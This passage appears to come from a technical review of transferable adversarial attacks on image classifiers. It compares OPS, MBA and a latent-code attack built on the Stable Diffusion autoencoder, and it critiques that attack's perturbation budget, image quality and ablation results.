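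Among the untargeted losses, a simple one had the highest fooling rates overall. It makes the class scores for the perturbed image point in a different direction from those for the clean image. Like NAG's diversity loss, it uses cosine distance, but it rewards only a change from the original prediction, not variety between perturbations. An attack can therefore do well without producing different outputs for different codes.

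Weng and colleagues conclude that single perturbations and generators do not differ significantly in fooling rate. Their untargeted transfer results fit this conclusion poorly, since the generator led by 19 or 20 points with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, though by less than 8 with VGG-19. The generator takes the image as input, so it can tailor each perturbation to that image. This may explain some of the gains that papers on varied perturbations attribute to variety, but not NAG's, because NAG does not take the image as input.

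### What newer attacks do with randomness

OPS (Operator-Perturbation-based Stochastic optimization) has the highest average in the 2026 benchmark, at 91.2% over the thirteen models. It reaches 90.6% on ViT, where ADA reaches 18.1%. OPS has no generator and instead applies random perturbations and transformations while it calculates gradients on the surrogate, then accumulates the results. Like DIM and variance tuning, it uses randomness to find one perturbation that works under many conditions. Its description mentions no reward for different runs producing different results.

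Other attacks vary the surrogate. MBA fine-tunes a network once to estimate a distribution over its weights, then draws several networks from that distribution and attacks them together. Wang and colleagues tested it with four convolutional surrogates. Its average success rate on the nine other models was 63.0%, compared with 52.2% for an attack that averaged the predictions of the four original networks. Although the surrogates vary, the attacker may still need only one perturbation per image.

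Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, describe an attack that does have a latent code, but the term means something different there. They use the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the grid back into an image. The attack starts from

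z₀ = Enc(x)

and then adjusts z by gradient ascent so that the decoded image, Dec(z), fools the surrogate.

ADA's code is a list of 16 random numbers that contains no information about the photograph, so the attacker can combine it with any image. In the Latent Transfer Attack, the code is a compressed description of one photograph. Decoding the code of a teapot photograph gives back the same picture, slightly blurred. The attacker gets this code without any random draw, then changes it to search for a better image, much as I-FGSM does by changing pixels.

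The randomness comes in elsewhere. At each of 150 steps, the attack resizes and crops the decoded image in four random ways and averages the loss over the four versions. The objective is

maximise over z: average over t of L( s(t(Dec(z))), y ) − 10 · P

where t is a random transformation and P is the average amount by which pixels exceed the budget. Every ten steps, the attack also smooths the changes to the code. It contains no diversity loss, and Shaar and colleagues used a single random seed for all runs, so their results don't show how much repeated runs would differ.

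The next table compares it with the best of seven other attacks on each group of unseen models. The figures are success rates in per cent, averaged here excluding the surrogate model.

| Surrogate | Latent Transfer Attack, convolutional | Best other attack, convolutional | Latent Transfer Attack, transformers | Best other attack, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.9 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 72.8 |
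| ResNet-152 | 91.2 | 98.0 | 91.7 | 82.5 |
| VGG-16 | 99.3 | 90.8 | 97.2 | 63.8 |

With the two ResNet surrogates, the advantage comes entirely from transformers, on which ADA did poorly. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack averaged 70.8% against five defences, compared with 47.9% for the next-best attack.

Larger perturbations may explain much of these gains. The nominal budget is 16, but the attack penalises larger changes rather than forbidding them. The penalty uses pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so exceeding the budget by 4 steps at every pixel adds a penalty of 10 × 4/255, or about 0.16. By comparison, cross-entropy rises by 4.5 when the probability of the true label falls from 90% to 1%, so the attacker has little reason to stay within the budget.

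The reported image quality confirms that the attack exceeds the limit of 16 steps per pixel. Shaar and colleagues give an average peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the changes grow, of 22.26 decibels. An attack that stayed within the limit could not score below 24.05. Their score corresponds to a typical change of nearly 20 steps. Part of this change comes from the autoencoder, because encoding and decoding a photograph without attacking it already changes pixels by about 13 steps. In a small test, eight viewers took 19% of the attacked images for originals, compared with 91.5% of the clean ones.

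Shaar and colleagues call the random transformations the main driver of transfer, but their ablation tests only partly support this. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, an attack that changed the code without random transformations, smoothing or a penalty already had an average success rate of 96.8%, and adding the transformations raised it to 98.1%. The transformations helped more when the attack also smoothed the code, raising the average from 82.0% to 90.3%.

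Shaar and colleagues also did not compare the Latent Transfer Attack with OPS, which has higher published success rates on all seven unseen, undefended models that both groups tested with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. On ViT, the success rate is 90.6% for OPS and 71.3% for the Latent Transfer Attack. These results come from separate experiments, but both groups also tested DiffAttack, and their results for it agree to within about two percentage points on every undefended model they share.
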